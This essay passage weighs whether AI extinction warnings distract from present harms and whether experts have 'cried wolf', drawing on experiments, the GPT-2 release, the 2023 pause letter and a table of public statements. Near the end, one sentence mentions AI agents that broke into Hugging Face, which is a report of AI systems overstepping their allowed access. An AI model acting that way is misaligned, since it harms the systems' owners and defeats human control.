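If the 10,800 people were divided equally among three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group would have about 1,200 members. A single experiment of that size could easily miss a drop of 0.1 standard deviations in concern about present harms. The three experiments combined would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.07. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore good evidence against a large short-term distraction effect, but it cannot rule out a tiny one.

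Participants in the experiments also had no reason to choose between the two concerns, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings change what institutions fund and regulate. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave out documented social and environmental harms.

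*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the causal steps in the institutional argument. Critics say that warnings of extinction attract investment by making AI seem powerful, but ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the warnings. The paper accepts more of the complaint that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

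Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of one set of headlines, so this evidence does not show how people respond to a warning after seeing many others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment on specialists that has the same limitation, because each participant was given just one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that did not discuss extinction. With 111 experts divided among four groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is many times the effect of most climate messages.

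### The charge that AI experts have cried wolf

Critics say that AI experts have warned of danger before and nothing happened. The oldest example they commonly use is GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first, citing fears of misuse, and published larger ones in stages. Journalists wrote headlines calling the program too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In November 2019, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

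The 2023 pause letter is the other main example. No leading laboratory paused for six months, companies released stronger models, and civilisation did not collapse. Defenders of such warnings reply that most were conditional or gave a low probability, so an uneventful year does not refute them. The texts of the warnings support much of this reply, but not all of it.

| Text | What its authors warned of or asked for | Date or probability given |
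|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, February 2019 | People could use such models for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI "can pose profound risks"; laboratories should pause for at least six months | None for any harm |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | None |

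OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were fairly ordinary, but the phrase "too dangerous to release" made them sound like a prediction of disaster. The company also described its decision as an experiment it might have got wrong. Criminals later used AI for fraud and impersonation, but with much better models, so the warning looks too cautious as a judgement about GPT-2 itself. The staged release cannot explain the lack of harm after November 2019, because anyone could download the full model from then on.

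The pause letter contains no forecast that could have failed within the six months of its proposed pause. Its signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and did not predict that they would. But their demand for an immediate halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 implied that the next generation might be dangerous. Readers who reasonably took it that way have since seen several generations without a catastrophe, which gives them some reason to trust the signatories' sense of urgency less.

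Experts who word their warnings vaguely avoid being proved wrong but can't earn trust by being right. This matters for the assessments because some of the people who write them also sign public letters. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, signed the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. A reader who dismisses the letters may also dismiss the report, although its writers had to weigh contrary evidence and the signatories did not.

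A few experts give numerical estimates of the risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. If humanity is still here in 2036, people should lose very little confidence in him, as in the earlier example of a 10% warning.

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction is nearly impossible to discredit by waiting, and nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true. Trust in the people who make it therefore has to depend on their smaller predictions, which others can check sooner. For example, researchers had warned for years about the behaviour shown by the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

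Public concern about AI recovered after 2023 instead of continuing to fall, and by September 2026 most Americans said they were following the debate. This suggests that false alarms had not badly damaged trust in these warnings. But the polls mostly asked about AI and the companies that make it. Someone can distrust both the companies and the scientists who warn about them, so pollsters would have to ask about the scientists to measure how much past alarms reduced trust.
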